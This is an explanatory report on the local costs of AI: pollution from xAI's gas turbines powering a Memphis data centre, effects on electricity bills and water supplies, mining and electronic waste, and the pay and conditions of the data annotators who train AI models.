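Global totals for electricity and carbon leave out smog and soot, which mainly harm people nearby, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. The best-known dispute over this local pollution concerns Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It supports Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, power the data centre.

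The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. The NAACP alleges that the companies installed at least 27 gas turbines without air permits between August and December 2025 (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The permit process lets a regulator examine a plant's emissions and require pollution controls. The turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts. At full capacity all year, they would produce 4.3 TWh, about eleven times the estimate for all of ChatGPT's prompts, though actual output is probably well below that.

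According to the NAACP's complaint against xAI, the data center's turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. In Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*, the plaintiffs' lawyers also list possible emissions of up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, and say that the Memphis area already fails national smog standards. The complaint describes the site as near communities of color, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. These figures are estimates of what the turbines could emit. They don't measure what residents have breathed or show how many people have become ill.

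The plant has also grown, from 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 to 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). That growth may explain why Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives much higher alleged emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

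xAI's defence is that Mississippi's environmental regulator told it in July 2025 that it needed no permits. The regulator considered the turbines mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP replied that each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). It asked the court in May to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls.

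The US government has tried to end the case. In October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the Justice Department could join the suit but not terminate it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it can terminate the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). In a brief to an appeals court, xAI supported the government's request to pause the suit and argued that the US military relies on Grok for targeting.

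On 30 October Brown refused to dismiss the suit and held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. The ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026), so the case was still open in early November 2026. If the NAACP wins, xAI could face penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A win might not end gas generation in Southaven, because xAI has a permit for a separate plant with 41 turbines.

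Other developers are turning to on-site gas because grid connections take so long. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is 30 to 55 times the capacity named in the NAACP's complaint. Only about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building. Developers also have to overbuild on-site plants, with 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand, to supply it reliably.

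### Electricity bills

A data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Much of a bill pays for power lines and plants, which cost nearly the same however much electricity they supply. On an imaginary grid with fixed costs of $100 million a year and sales of 1,000 GWh, each kWh carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A data centre that buys another 250 GWh from spare capacity lowers that to 8 cents. If serving the data centre requires new lines and plants costing $50 million a year, the figure rises to 12 cents for everyone, unless the regulator makes the data centre pay for them.

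The IEA also concludes that data centres do not necessarily raise electricity prices but can do so where supply is tight. They are large, cluster together and are built faster than power plants, so they often trigger new investment. Developers tend to request bigger grid connections than they need at first and fill the buildings gradually. If a utility builds for demand that arrives late or never, other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment.

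According to Aczel and colleagues, data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5% in 2015. That was more than all urban households used. At that share, the rules for dividing costs matter a great deal. Regulators can charge data centres for the grid upgrades they require, or offer faster connections to those that agree to cut their use when supply is short.

### Chips, mines and waste

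The IEA and UN emissions figures cover electricity use but not making the equipment. Including manufacturing would probably raise the totals only slightly. It was a small share of emissions for Olmo 3, which used Texan electricity, and the world-average grid is closer in carbon intensity to that supply than to France's much cleaner one. Manufacturing's share will grow as electricity gets cleaner.

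Carbon is a poor measure of how mining affects people nearby. AI hardware and its power supplies use copper, cobalt, lithium, rare earths and gallium. Aczel and colleagues describe small-scale copper miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo who work in unsafe conditions and receive little of the money that technology companies make. Mining can also pollute land and use up water, often where environmental oversight is weak. AI's share of this harm is unknown, since other industries use the same metals.

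AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, according to the UN report, though the amount will depend heavily on how long operators keep their machines. Lead, cadmium and mercury from poorly handled waste can contaminate soil and water. In Guiyu, China, workers have dismantled discarded devices in the open air. Low-income economies with few safeguards process much of the waste, while the United States and China hold over 90% of the specialised computing capacity.

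### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

Defenders of AI reply that it can reduce energy use elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. That equals roughly 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. The real advantage would be smaller, because much of the saving would be fuel, and generating one unit of electricity often takes two or more units of fuel.

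Much of this potential comes from running factories and equipment better. In energy-intensive industries, AI could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points. It can also detect faults in transformers before they fail and let operators carry more power on existing lines. Most of these systems predict or control things instead of generating text or pictures, so the savings are little help in judging whether a video generator is worth the electricity it uses.

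The IEA's estimate also depends on overcoming barriers to adoption. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was the biggest. Limited access to data is another, since open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. For now, AI's own energy use is growing faster than the uptake of these applications, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

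AI companies also help finance cleaner power. The technology sector signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. Data-centre operators have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024. Such contracts reduce emissions if they lead to plants that nobody would otherwise have built, and the reactors covered by conditional agreements may never produce electricity.

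Economic growth from AI could cancel out the savings. The IEA estimates that if AI makes economies more productive, the extra activity could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, about as much as AI applications might save. It expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than this growth.

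## How much water do data centres use?

American data centres consumed about 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and the power stations supplying them consumed another 211 billion. (An American gallon is 3.8 litres.) ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) takes these estimates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and puts the total at less than 1% of US water consumption. On-site use tripled between 2014 and 2023, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. Other published totals are many times higher or lower, mostly because analysts count different things.

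### How heat leaves the building

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which the operator has to move outdoors without interruption. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes a common arrangement with three loops:

1. Air or liquid flows past the chips, picks up their heat and carries it to a heat exchanger, where two fluids trade heat without mixing.
2. A second loop, usually of chilled water, takes the heat to a chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine.
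3. A third loop takes the heat from the chiller to the outside air, often through a cooling tower.

Most of the water loss happens in the cooling tower. Warm water sprays downwards while air rises through it, and the part that evaporates carries heat away. The rest, now cooler, returns to the chiller. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the water and replaces it. A typical data centre loses 74% of the water it takes in and sends the rest back, according to the Pacific Institute (2026).

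A dry cooler blows outside air over a coil of warm liquid, like a car radiator, and evaporates no water. Some operators run dry coolers for most of the year and spray water into the incoming air on hot days.

Companies often describe a data centre as "closed-loop", which can mislead because the liquid around the chips may circulate for years while a cooling tower outside evaporates water all summer. Filling the closed loop takes little water. Masanet calculates that the chilled-water loop of a large, 100-megawatt data centre holds 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

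### What counts as use

Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes in, and consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. A home consumes only 5–15% of the water it withdraws, because most of it goes back down the drain. Data centres consume 70–90%, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). Comparing a data centre's consumption with the withdrawal of homes therefore makes the data centre's water use look smaller than it is.

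Analysts also divide water use into three scopes: on site, at power stations and in manufacturing. Power stations boil water to drive turbines and use more to cool the steam. Some withdraw large volumes of cooling water and return nearly all of it, so in the studies Masanet collected, withdrawals run as high as 200 litres per kWh while consumption stays below 5. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 consumed about 700,000 litres on site, and 5.4 million in total when the water used to generate its electricity is included.

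Manufacturing is the least studied scope of water use, and only five of the 31 studies that Masanet reviewed quantify it. Making one microchip takes 2.1 to 2.6 gallons of water, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem*.

Published estimates of cooling's share of total water use vary widely. The Lawrence Berkeley figures, which exclude manufacturing, imply about 8%. James (2026), in *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones*, reports 4% from an analysis that includes chip factories. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Data Centers Consume 80-215% More Water When Power Generation Is Included* (2026) implies that cooling accounts for between a third and just over half of the water used for cooling and power generation combined.

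### Why estimates for one country differ 24-fold

Masanet writes the standard calculation as an equation, which in simplified form is:

Water = computing electricity × (on-site water per kWh + PUE × power-station water per kWh)

PUE, the building's overhead, appears because power stations also have to supply the electricity for cooling. Masanet filled in the equation twice for the United States in 2030, taking low and high inputs from published work:

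| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity (TWh) | 295 | 612 |
| On-site water (litres per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Power-station water (litres per kWh) | 1.11 | 7.6 |
| Water per kWh of computing (litres) | 1.4 | 15.8 |
| Total consumed (trillion litres) | 0.4 | 9.7 |

The two totals differ by a factor of about 24. The electricity forecasts account for only a factor of two, and the assumptions about water and overhead account for a factor of about 12. The assumption about power-station water matters most. Changing only that figure in the high case, from 7.6 to 1.11, cuts the total from 9.7 to 2.7 trillion litres.

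Much of the disagreement about how much water power stations use concerns hydroelectric dams. Water evaporates from the surface of a reservoir, and an analyst has to decide how much of that loss to attribute to electricity. The analyst can count all the evaporation or subtract what the river and its vegetation would have lost without the dam. The result can then be attributed entirely to electricity or divided among electricity, irrigation, flood control and recreation. For American hydropower, these choices produce estimates from 4.32 to 84 litres per kWh. On a grid that gets 6% of its power from dams, the lowest estimate adds a quarter of a litre to every kWh and the highest adds 5 litres.

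The low input of 1.11 excludes hydropower. The high input almost certainly includes it, because a national average of 7.6 is hard to reach when other kinds of plant consume less than 5. The high input also relies on data from 1995–2000. Readers usually can't tell which convention a study followed, because 85% of the studies that covered power generation did not explain how they treated reservoirs.

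The UN University's global estimate is near the top of this range. Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of data centres' electricity at 4.5 trillion litres for 2025 and 9.3 trillion for 2030, excluding water used for on-site cooling. Dividing these figures by their electricity totals gives about 10 litres per kWh, more than Masanet's highest American value. Counting reservoirs generously would explain this high figure.

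Masanet's 24-fold gap comes from combining extremes, so it is wider than the gap between two careful studies would be. But three of the high case's four inputs come from the same published sources, so it is not purely hypothetical.

### Why the hottest day matters more than the year

Han and colleagues avoid the problem of dams by counting only the water that data centres take in for cooling. Using the 2024 sustainability reports of twelve large operators, they projected that American data centres will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons a year by 2030 if their water use per kWh stays the same. Cutting that rate by 10% a year would roughly halve that total.

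The projected withdrawals are 0.6–1.1% of what public water systems supply. Data centres would account for a larger share, 4–7%, of the water consumed from those systems (taken and not returned), because other customers return most of what they take. ITIF's figure of under 1% is a share of all American water consumption, including irrigation, so it does not conflict with these percentages.

A water utility has to build its pumps, pipes and treatment plants to meet demand on the day of the year when customers use the most water. Engineers divide that day's use by the average daily use to get a peaking factor. Han and colleagues estimate that this factor is 3 to 10 for data centres and say it often reaches 6. It is 1.5 to 2.5 for a utility's other customers combined.

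In an invented but realistic example, a data centre uses 73 million gallons of water a year, or 200,000 a day on average, in a town that uses 3 million gallons a day. The data centre adds less than 7% to the town's annual demand. The town's water system can deliver 840,000 gallons more than existing customers need on their busiest day. That was the average margin for systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people in the last national survey, in 2006.

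- Average day: the data centre needs 200,000 gallons, and the town has plenty.
- Hottest day: the data centre needs 6 × 200,000 = 1.2 million gallons, and the town is 360,000 short.

If the operator then halves its annual water use by cooling without water in mild weather, it can report a large saving, but the town is still 360,000 gallons short on the hottest day. Storage tanks help for some hours, but not through a heatwave lasting weeks.

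There is little evidence for the factor of 6, because few operators disclose their peak water use. Monthly bills for a data centre in Iowa showed that it used 4.3 times as much water in its busiest month as in an average month. Han and colleagues multiplied this by 1.5, a standard allowance for differences between days, to get 6.45. In The Dalles, Oregon, the measured factor was only 2.2 in a part of the water network where the main user is a data centre with cooling towers. High factors are typical of data centres that evaporate water only in hot weather. Han and colleagues use a lower factor of 4.5 in their national projection. At today's rate of water use, they still project that data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030, compared with the roughly 1,000 million that New York City uses.

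In 2025, a data centre project in Newton County, Georgia, asked for about 6 million gallons of water a day, enough to exhaust the county's spare supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority told the *New York Times*. Han and colleagues cite a projection that, without outside funding, paying for new capacity would raise local water rates by 33% over two years, compared with about 2% in a normal year. Part of that increase would pay for growth other than data centres.

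In Lebanon, Indiana, Meta is building a data centre whose chips sit in a closed liquid loop, but it has secured 8 million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. If the planned peak is 6.3 times the average, as Han and colleagues estimate, the data centre would use only about 1.3 million gallons on an average day. The state is helping to finance the district's water project, which will cost over $1 billion, add 25 million gallons a day of supply and expand wastewater treatment. Meta won't receive its full allocation until 2031, and the data centre may not be able to run at full capacity before then. Operators often reserve more than they expect to use, so Meta may never draw the full 8 million gallons a day, but the utility still has to build enough capacity to supply it.

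### A bottle of water per conversation

The best-known claim about AI and water comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a 2023 paper by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues. They estimated that GPT-3 consumed a half-litre bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres each, counting both cooling and power generation. Stronger versions of the claim have since circulated. According to the Western States Water Council's *Data Centers*, a speaker from the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy said in a May 2026 webinar that each 100-word prompt uses one bottle, which is 10 to 50 times the original estimate.

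Even the original estimate is now too high for a short answer. At the low and high rates in Masanet's example, an answer that uses 0.34 Wh would consume between 0.5 and 5 millilitres of water, so a bottle would cover between 90 and 1,000 answers. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres is lower still because it excludes the water used by power stations. A task delegated to a coding agent, at 150 Wh, would consume 0.2 to 2.4 litres, so a bottle per request is a reasonable estimate for that kind of work.

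### More water than California's cities

Amir (September 2026) reported in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* that data centres in seven states consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water, more than all the cities in California. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons. The figure comes from *Water Behind the Watts* (2026), a report by Ceres, a non-profit group that works with investors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026), it covers freshwater used to generate electricity, and the California figure of 8 million acre-feet is the state's average urban demand.

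The Ceres total of 10.4 million acre-feet is water withdrawn, not consumed. Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* describes it as withdrawals, and the arithmetic supports this. American data centres used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024, the year Ceres modelled, and about half of them are in the seven states. Dividing the total by half of that electricity gives well over 100 litres per kWh, at least twenty times what thermal plants consume per kWh. Lawrence Berkeley estimates that powering every data centre in the country consumes about 650,000 acre-feet, a sixteenth of the Ceres figure for half of them.

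Most of the 10.4 million acre-feet withdrawn goes back to rivers and lakes, where other people can use it. Some of it may only have passed through a dam's turbines, since Trellis names hydroelectricity and fossil fuels as the heaviest users. Withdrawals still matter, because a power station that draws heavily on a river may have to cut its output in a drought, and the water it returns is warmer.

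### Is the water problem exaggerated?

People who think so can point to the small national share and to errors like that one. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, concludes from the figures that the problem can be solved. Utilities around the world lose about 30% of their treated water to leaks, far more than all data centres use, according to Akinade and colleagues. Phoenix New Times reported that an earlier Ceres study of Phoenix was criticised for not comparing data centres with the region's other water users. Ceres replied that companies seldom acknowledge the water used to generate their power.

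Some reassuring comparisons are no better than the alarming ones. A popular one compares the water needed for a hamburger with the water needed for chatbot prompts. The hamburger's total is mostly rain that fell on fields of animal feed, and less than 2% of the water counted for the meat may come from public supplies. The total for prompts, however, often includes only treated water piped to a data centre.

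The main reply to national averages is that water is supplied locally. Akinade and colleagues calculated how much of the local utility's peak-day capacity one data centre's evaporation would take up at ten American sites, and the results ranged from 0.2% to 134%. They also cite a study of rivers in drought, in which a withdrawal of 14 million litres a day took 0.05% of the Missouri's available flow and 104% of the Salt River's in Arizona. Ren co-wrote the Akinade paper, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* and the 2023 bottle estimate, so the three are not independent, though the cases in Georgia and Indiana rest on public records and news reports.

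Since 2022, two-thirds of new American data-centre construction has been in areas of high water stress, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*. In Texas, data centres could account for 3% to 9% of all water use by 2040, including the water used to generate their power, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain* (2026). Individual sites can also use far more water than forecast. Aczel and colleagues describe a Microsoft complex in the Netherlands that used 84 million litres in 2021, a year of severe drought, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million.

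The local argument is stronger for a town council's decision, because water is hard to move over long distances and a surplus in Oregon doesn't help Georgia. ITIF may still be right that the problem can be solved. Han and colleagues value the new capacity needed by 2030 at $7 to $58 billion without efficiency gains, which is small beside the $700 billion that technology companies expect to spend on American data centres in 2026 alone. A small utility can't raise such sums easily, so it matters whether the developer or the other customers pay. Amazon has pledged up to $400 million for water infrastructure in Louisiana, but in Newton County households may have to pay.

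### Saving water can cost electricity

Dry coolers do not evaporate water, but they have to move much more air and often need chillers as well. Technology companies report that evaporative cooling uses 25–35% less electricity than air cooling, especially in summer. The difference over a full year can be much smaller. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry data centre had a PUE 6–10% higher than its evaporative one. Dry cooling therefore reduces demand on the water system on the hottest days but increases demand on the power grid.

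Dry cooling also moves some of the water use to power stations. One large operator's American data centres consumed 1.13 litres on site per kWh of computing in 2024. If dry cooling eliminated that but used an extra 0.1 kWh of electricity per kWh of computing, power stations would consume another 0.1 litres at Masanet's low rate, and the switch would save about a litre. At the UN University's world average of 10 litres per kWh, they would consume another litre, cancelling nearly all the saving.

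The UN University uses Brazil's hydropower as an example of low-carbon electricity that requires a lot of water. Electricity in Brazil has nearly three times the average water footprint per kWh. By that measure, dry cooling there would use almost three extra litres at the reservoirs for every litre it saved at the data centre. In practice, it would cause little of this extra loss, because about as much water evaporates from a reservoir whether or not a data centre buys its electricity. The comparison is more useful for deciding whether to build another dam. Bioenergy does require extra water wherever farmers irrigate the crops, and Aczel and colleagues put its water footprint at more than 30 times that of coal.

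Combining the water used at data centres and power stations into one total also hides whose supply it comes from. A data centre usually uses treated drinking water from the local utility, while a power station generally uses untreated water, often from a different river. Harvard researchers therefore treat the two as separate problems, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). In Uruguay, Google gave priority to the local supply. During the country's worst drought in seven decades, residents objected to a planned data centre that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, and the company switched the design to air cooling.

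Newer AI hardware may weaken the trade-off. Chips cooled by liquid at 45°C can shed their heat through a dry cooler without a chiller when the outside air is below about 40°C, as it is nearly everywhere for most of the year. But Meta's data centre in Indiana uses liquid cooling and still needs 8 million gallons of water a day, partly because such buildings also contain ordinary servers and storage that have to stay cooler.

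## Who labels the data, and on what terms?

The people who label a model's data can live anywhere with an internet connection, and nobody knows how many there are. One platform, Outlier, has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Many of these freelancers may do very little work.

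### What data workers do

Some workers label pictures, recordings or text. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan annotator, described zooming in on crime-scene images to outline the wounds of dead people. A model needs thousands of these annotated images to learn to write an autopsy report.

Raters judge what a system produces. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, describes the work of Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results for a contractor called Telus. Gill sees the output of two versions of the search engine side by side and ranks them. Chatbot raters do the same with pairs of replies, and developers then train the model to produce more of the kind that raters prefer. Other workers write answers for a chatbot to imitate, or try to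 provoke it into a false or dangerous reply before the public does.

People have to read or watch violent and sexual material before a filter can be trained to recognise it. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second shift as the human behind AI "sex bots", exchanging messages with lonely people under invented identities.

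Workers also sell data about themselves. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project that bought photos and short videos of people's identity documents. It paid $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India, and did not name the buyer.

### The chain between worker and AI company

AI companies usually buy data labelling from suppliers. Outsourcing firms such as Sama and Teleperformance hire staff for offices in cities like Nairobi, while platforms such as Outlier and Appen hand out tasks to freelancers at home. The work can pass through several companies. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli describes an American company that hires a Chinese platform, which in turn hires a Japanese one. GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's products, employs some workers itself and gets others through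 at least seven staffing firms. Some of those firms give their workers no paid time off, even for illness.

Secrecy makes the chain hard to follow, even for the people in it. Platforms often describe projects only by a nickname, so workers can't tell whom they are helping. Dias cites an investigation that found Appen had supplied a secret American military unit without its African workers knowing.

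The most detailed account of the companies that supply data workers comes from SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies. SOMO's report *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) identifies at least 30 suppliers used by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 used by Amazon. A supplier may depend on one client for nearly half its profits, while the client can switch to another supplier. SOMO argues that the technology companies therefore shape working conditions through the prices and deadlines they set, even though they don't employ the workers. Amazon says it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers.

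Google's dealings with Appen show how much power a client has. Google ended a contract with Appen that was worth $83 million, according to Chang (2024), after American raters had asked for a rise from $10 to $14 an hour. Workers at other suppliers could easily conclude that the demand caused the decision, although the timing doesn't prove it.

### How the terms shift risk to the worker

Unlike salaried employees, freelancers on piece rates are not paid for the extra time when a task takes longer than expected, or for the time when there is no work. Dias describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They had to judge 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and received $3.50 for a completed hour. Someone who needed two minutes per post would take 80 minutes to earn the same sum, or $2.63 an hour. In many cases the workers received nothing at all. Some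 used ChatGPT to keep up, so some of the judgements Meta was paying humans to make came from a chatbot.

Time limits can cut pay much more sharply. Outlier workers in Europe told researchers that they usually had about 20 minutes to finish a task and that the platform halved the pay if they ran over, according to the Italian news report *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026). If a task paid $10, a worker who finished in 20 minutes would earn $30 an hour, while one who took 25 minutes would earn $12 an hour.

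Workers on Outlier also spend unpaid time watching for tasks, because they don't know when the next batch will come. Several people can see each batch at once, and the fastest to click gets the work. The Pulitzer Center found that workers on another platform, Mindrift, had to post elephant emojis to claim places on a project named "Elephant", and that those who were too slow got none.

A platform can also suspend a worker's account, which ends their income without a formal dismissal. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers against standards for decent work, reviewed online platforms and found only eight with a satisfactory process for decisions that affect workers. Appen was not among them, but this does not prove bad practice, because Fairwork withholds a point whenever it lacks evidence.

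Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) make it harder to challenge any of this. They legitimately protect clients' unreleased products, but Appen also tells workers in its terms not to discuss confidential matters in outside chat groups, where workers share information about tasks and pay. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for Germany's development agency based on consultations in Africa and Asia, concludes that NDAs routinely stop workers from reporting harm or seeking redress.

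### What American workers reported

Data workers in rich countries face these conditions too. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which would pay $22,620 a year. That figure excludes income from other work, and 55% of the workers had at least one other job.

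Two-thirds of respondents (66%) spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for such time. For a worker on the median wage and hours, the effect is easy to calculate:

- 29 paid hours × $15 = $435 a week
- With 3 unpaid hours of waiting: $435 ÷ 32 = $13.59 an hour
- With 8 unpaid hours of waiting: $435 ÷ 37 = $11.76 an hour

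Only 23% of respondents had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Most of those with time targets felt the targets were often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. If they are right, these terms also harm the buyer of the labels, because its model learns from rushed judgements.

The way the organisers recruited respondents limits what these percentages can show. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. In the introduction to the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA stated that one aim was to support organisations "working to build worker power". People with grievances were probably more likely to answer. There is also no list of all American data workers that could be used to draw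 a random sample or correct a biased one.

The true share who wait three hours a week could therefore be well below 66%. The pay figures are probably less distorted, because satisfied and dissatisfied raters in the same job at the same contractor tend to earn the same rate. Small differences are weak evidence, since the study puts the share of independent contractors at 23% in one place and 19% in another. The study shows that low pay and unpaid waiting occur at large American contractors, including ones that work for Google.

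### The Kenyan record

Kenya became the best-known case in January 2023, when *TIME* reported on Sama's work there for OpenAI. Sama's employees read tens of thousands of passages describing murder, rape and child abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to filter out such text. They took home as little as $1.32 an hour, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. OpenAI paid Sama a contract rate of $12.50 an hour, according to *TIME*. Sama replied that this rate also had to cover its buildings, benefits and supervisors.

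Sama has since stopped moderating content, though it still annotates data. Fairwork (2025) assessed its offices in Kenya and Uganda and gave the company 3 out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Sama had reached the earlier score only after promising 24 changes, and two years later Fairwork could not confirm seven of them. The company pays more than the legal minimum and pays on time. Its lowest salary in Kenya is 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. For a 45-hour week that is roughly $1.22 an hour, slightly less than the lowest rate in *TIME*'s report, partly because the shilling has fallen against the dollar. Sama calls its salaries living wages, but it leaves the cost of feeding dependants out of its calculation.

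Workers told Fairwork that job insecurity troubled them as much as pay. Sama offers no permanent contracts, even to people who have worked there for years. When a contract ends, the company may "bench" the worker, who waits unpaid for a new contract that may not come. Workers said this made them afraid to complain and willing to work unpaid overtime. Sama has changed its overtime policy in response and promised to keep complaints from affecting renewals.

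After Sama refused to allow access to its offices or a company-wide survey, Fairwork interviewed 32 workers it found through unions, other contacts and a public call. The sample may therefore include a disproportionate number of dissatisfied workers, although Sama could have allowed a more representative one.

Company documents avoid that problem. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria request their personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which can apply to workers in Africa when their employer sends their data to or from Europe. The requests produced employment contracts and NDAs that the workers had signed but never received copies of. The contracts did not describe the kind of material moderators would see. Five of the seven researchers belong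 to the African Content Moderators Union, but their sympathies can't change the wording of the contracts. The study covers only four cases, so it can't show how common such contracts are.

#### Evidence on trauma

Asia told Koebler that the work caused insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and a loss of sexual feeling that damaged Asia's marriage. Kanyugi described spending whole days looking at corpses with no mental-health support. These accounts show how the work can cause harm, but they don't establish how common that harm is.

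The strongest clinical evidence comes from a lawsuit by former Facebook moderators against Meta and Sama. In December 2024 their lawyers filed reports by Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenya's main public hospital, who had diagnosed PTSD, mostly severe, in more than 140 of the 185 claimants. That proportion can't be applied to all data workers, because the moderators were seeking compensation and were not compared with similar people who had done other work. Their job was also to screen social-media posts, not to train a chatbot. But so many diagnoses among people with the same job are hard to blame on individual fragility, and the worst annotation tasks involve the same kind of material.

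Workers have had some success in holding the client responsible for its supplier's conduct. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal held that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya even though Sama had employed them. The ruling concerned jurisdiction and did not decide whether Meta had done wrong. Lawmakers may close this route. Kenya's parliament was considering a bill in 2025 that could limit outsourcing firms' liability, and 35 workers had gone to court to challenge it, according to Fairwork.

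### Surveillance at Outlier

Scale AI, the American company that runs Outlier, supplies Meta, OpenAI, Google and the US government. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against it under the GDPR, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, lists three grievances: tracking software on workers' devices, repeated face scans by Persona, an identity-checking firm, and Scale AI's failure to answer requests for personal data.

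According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the complaints refer to as many as 19 trackers, and the French one alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, with network requests every few seconds. Other trackers belonged to social networks, including LinkedIn and Facebook. Facebook's owner, Meta, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

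Scale AI calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It says it discloses its practices, obtains consent, and needs such tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people correctly. The identity checks address a real problem, since AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in European workers' accounts, which lets strangers work under somebody else's name. But this fraud doesn't explain why a social network would need to know what an annotator is doing. The consent claim is also weak, because European law requires consent to be freely given and a worker who refuses may lose the job, though no regulator has ruled yet.

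The complaints draw on research by DiPLab, a group that studies platform labour, and Reversing.Works, a technical collective. The two groups interviewed 35 Outlier workers in Europe, most of them graduates. The workers earned about €1,200 a month on average, 30% less than their cost of living.

### Experts and AI raters

As chatbots improve, ordinary raters can no longer judge all their answers. Checking a proof or a diagnosis takes someone who could have produced it, so developers increasingly look for specialists. The result is a very wide range of pay:

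| Workers | Reported pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier specialists in biology, coding or Malay | $30–50 an hour | Advertised rates, Dawn |
| American data workers | $15 an hour | Median of 160 responses, AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Brazilian fact-checkers | $3.50 an hour | Reporting on one project, Dias |
| Sama staff in Kenya | About $1.22 an hour | Lowest salary, Fairwork, assuming 45 hours a week |
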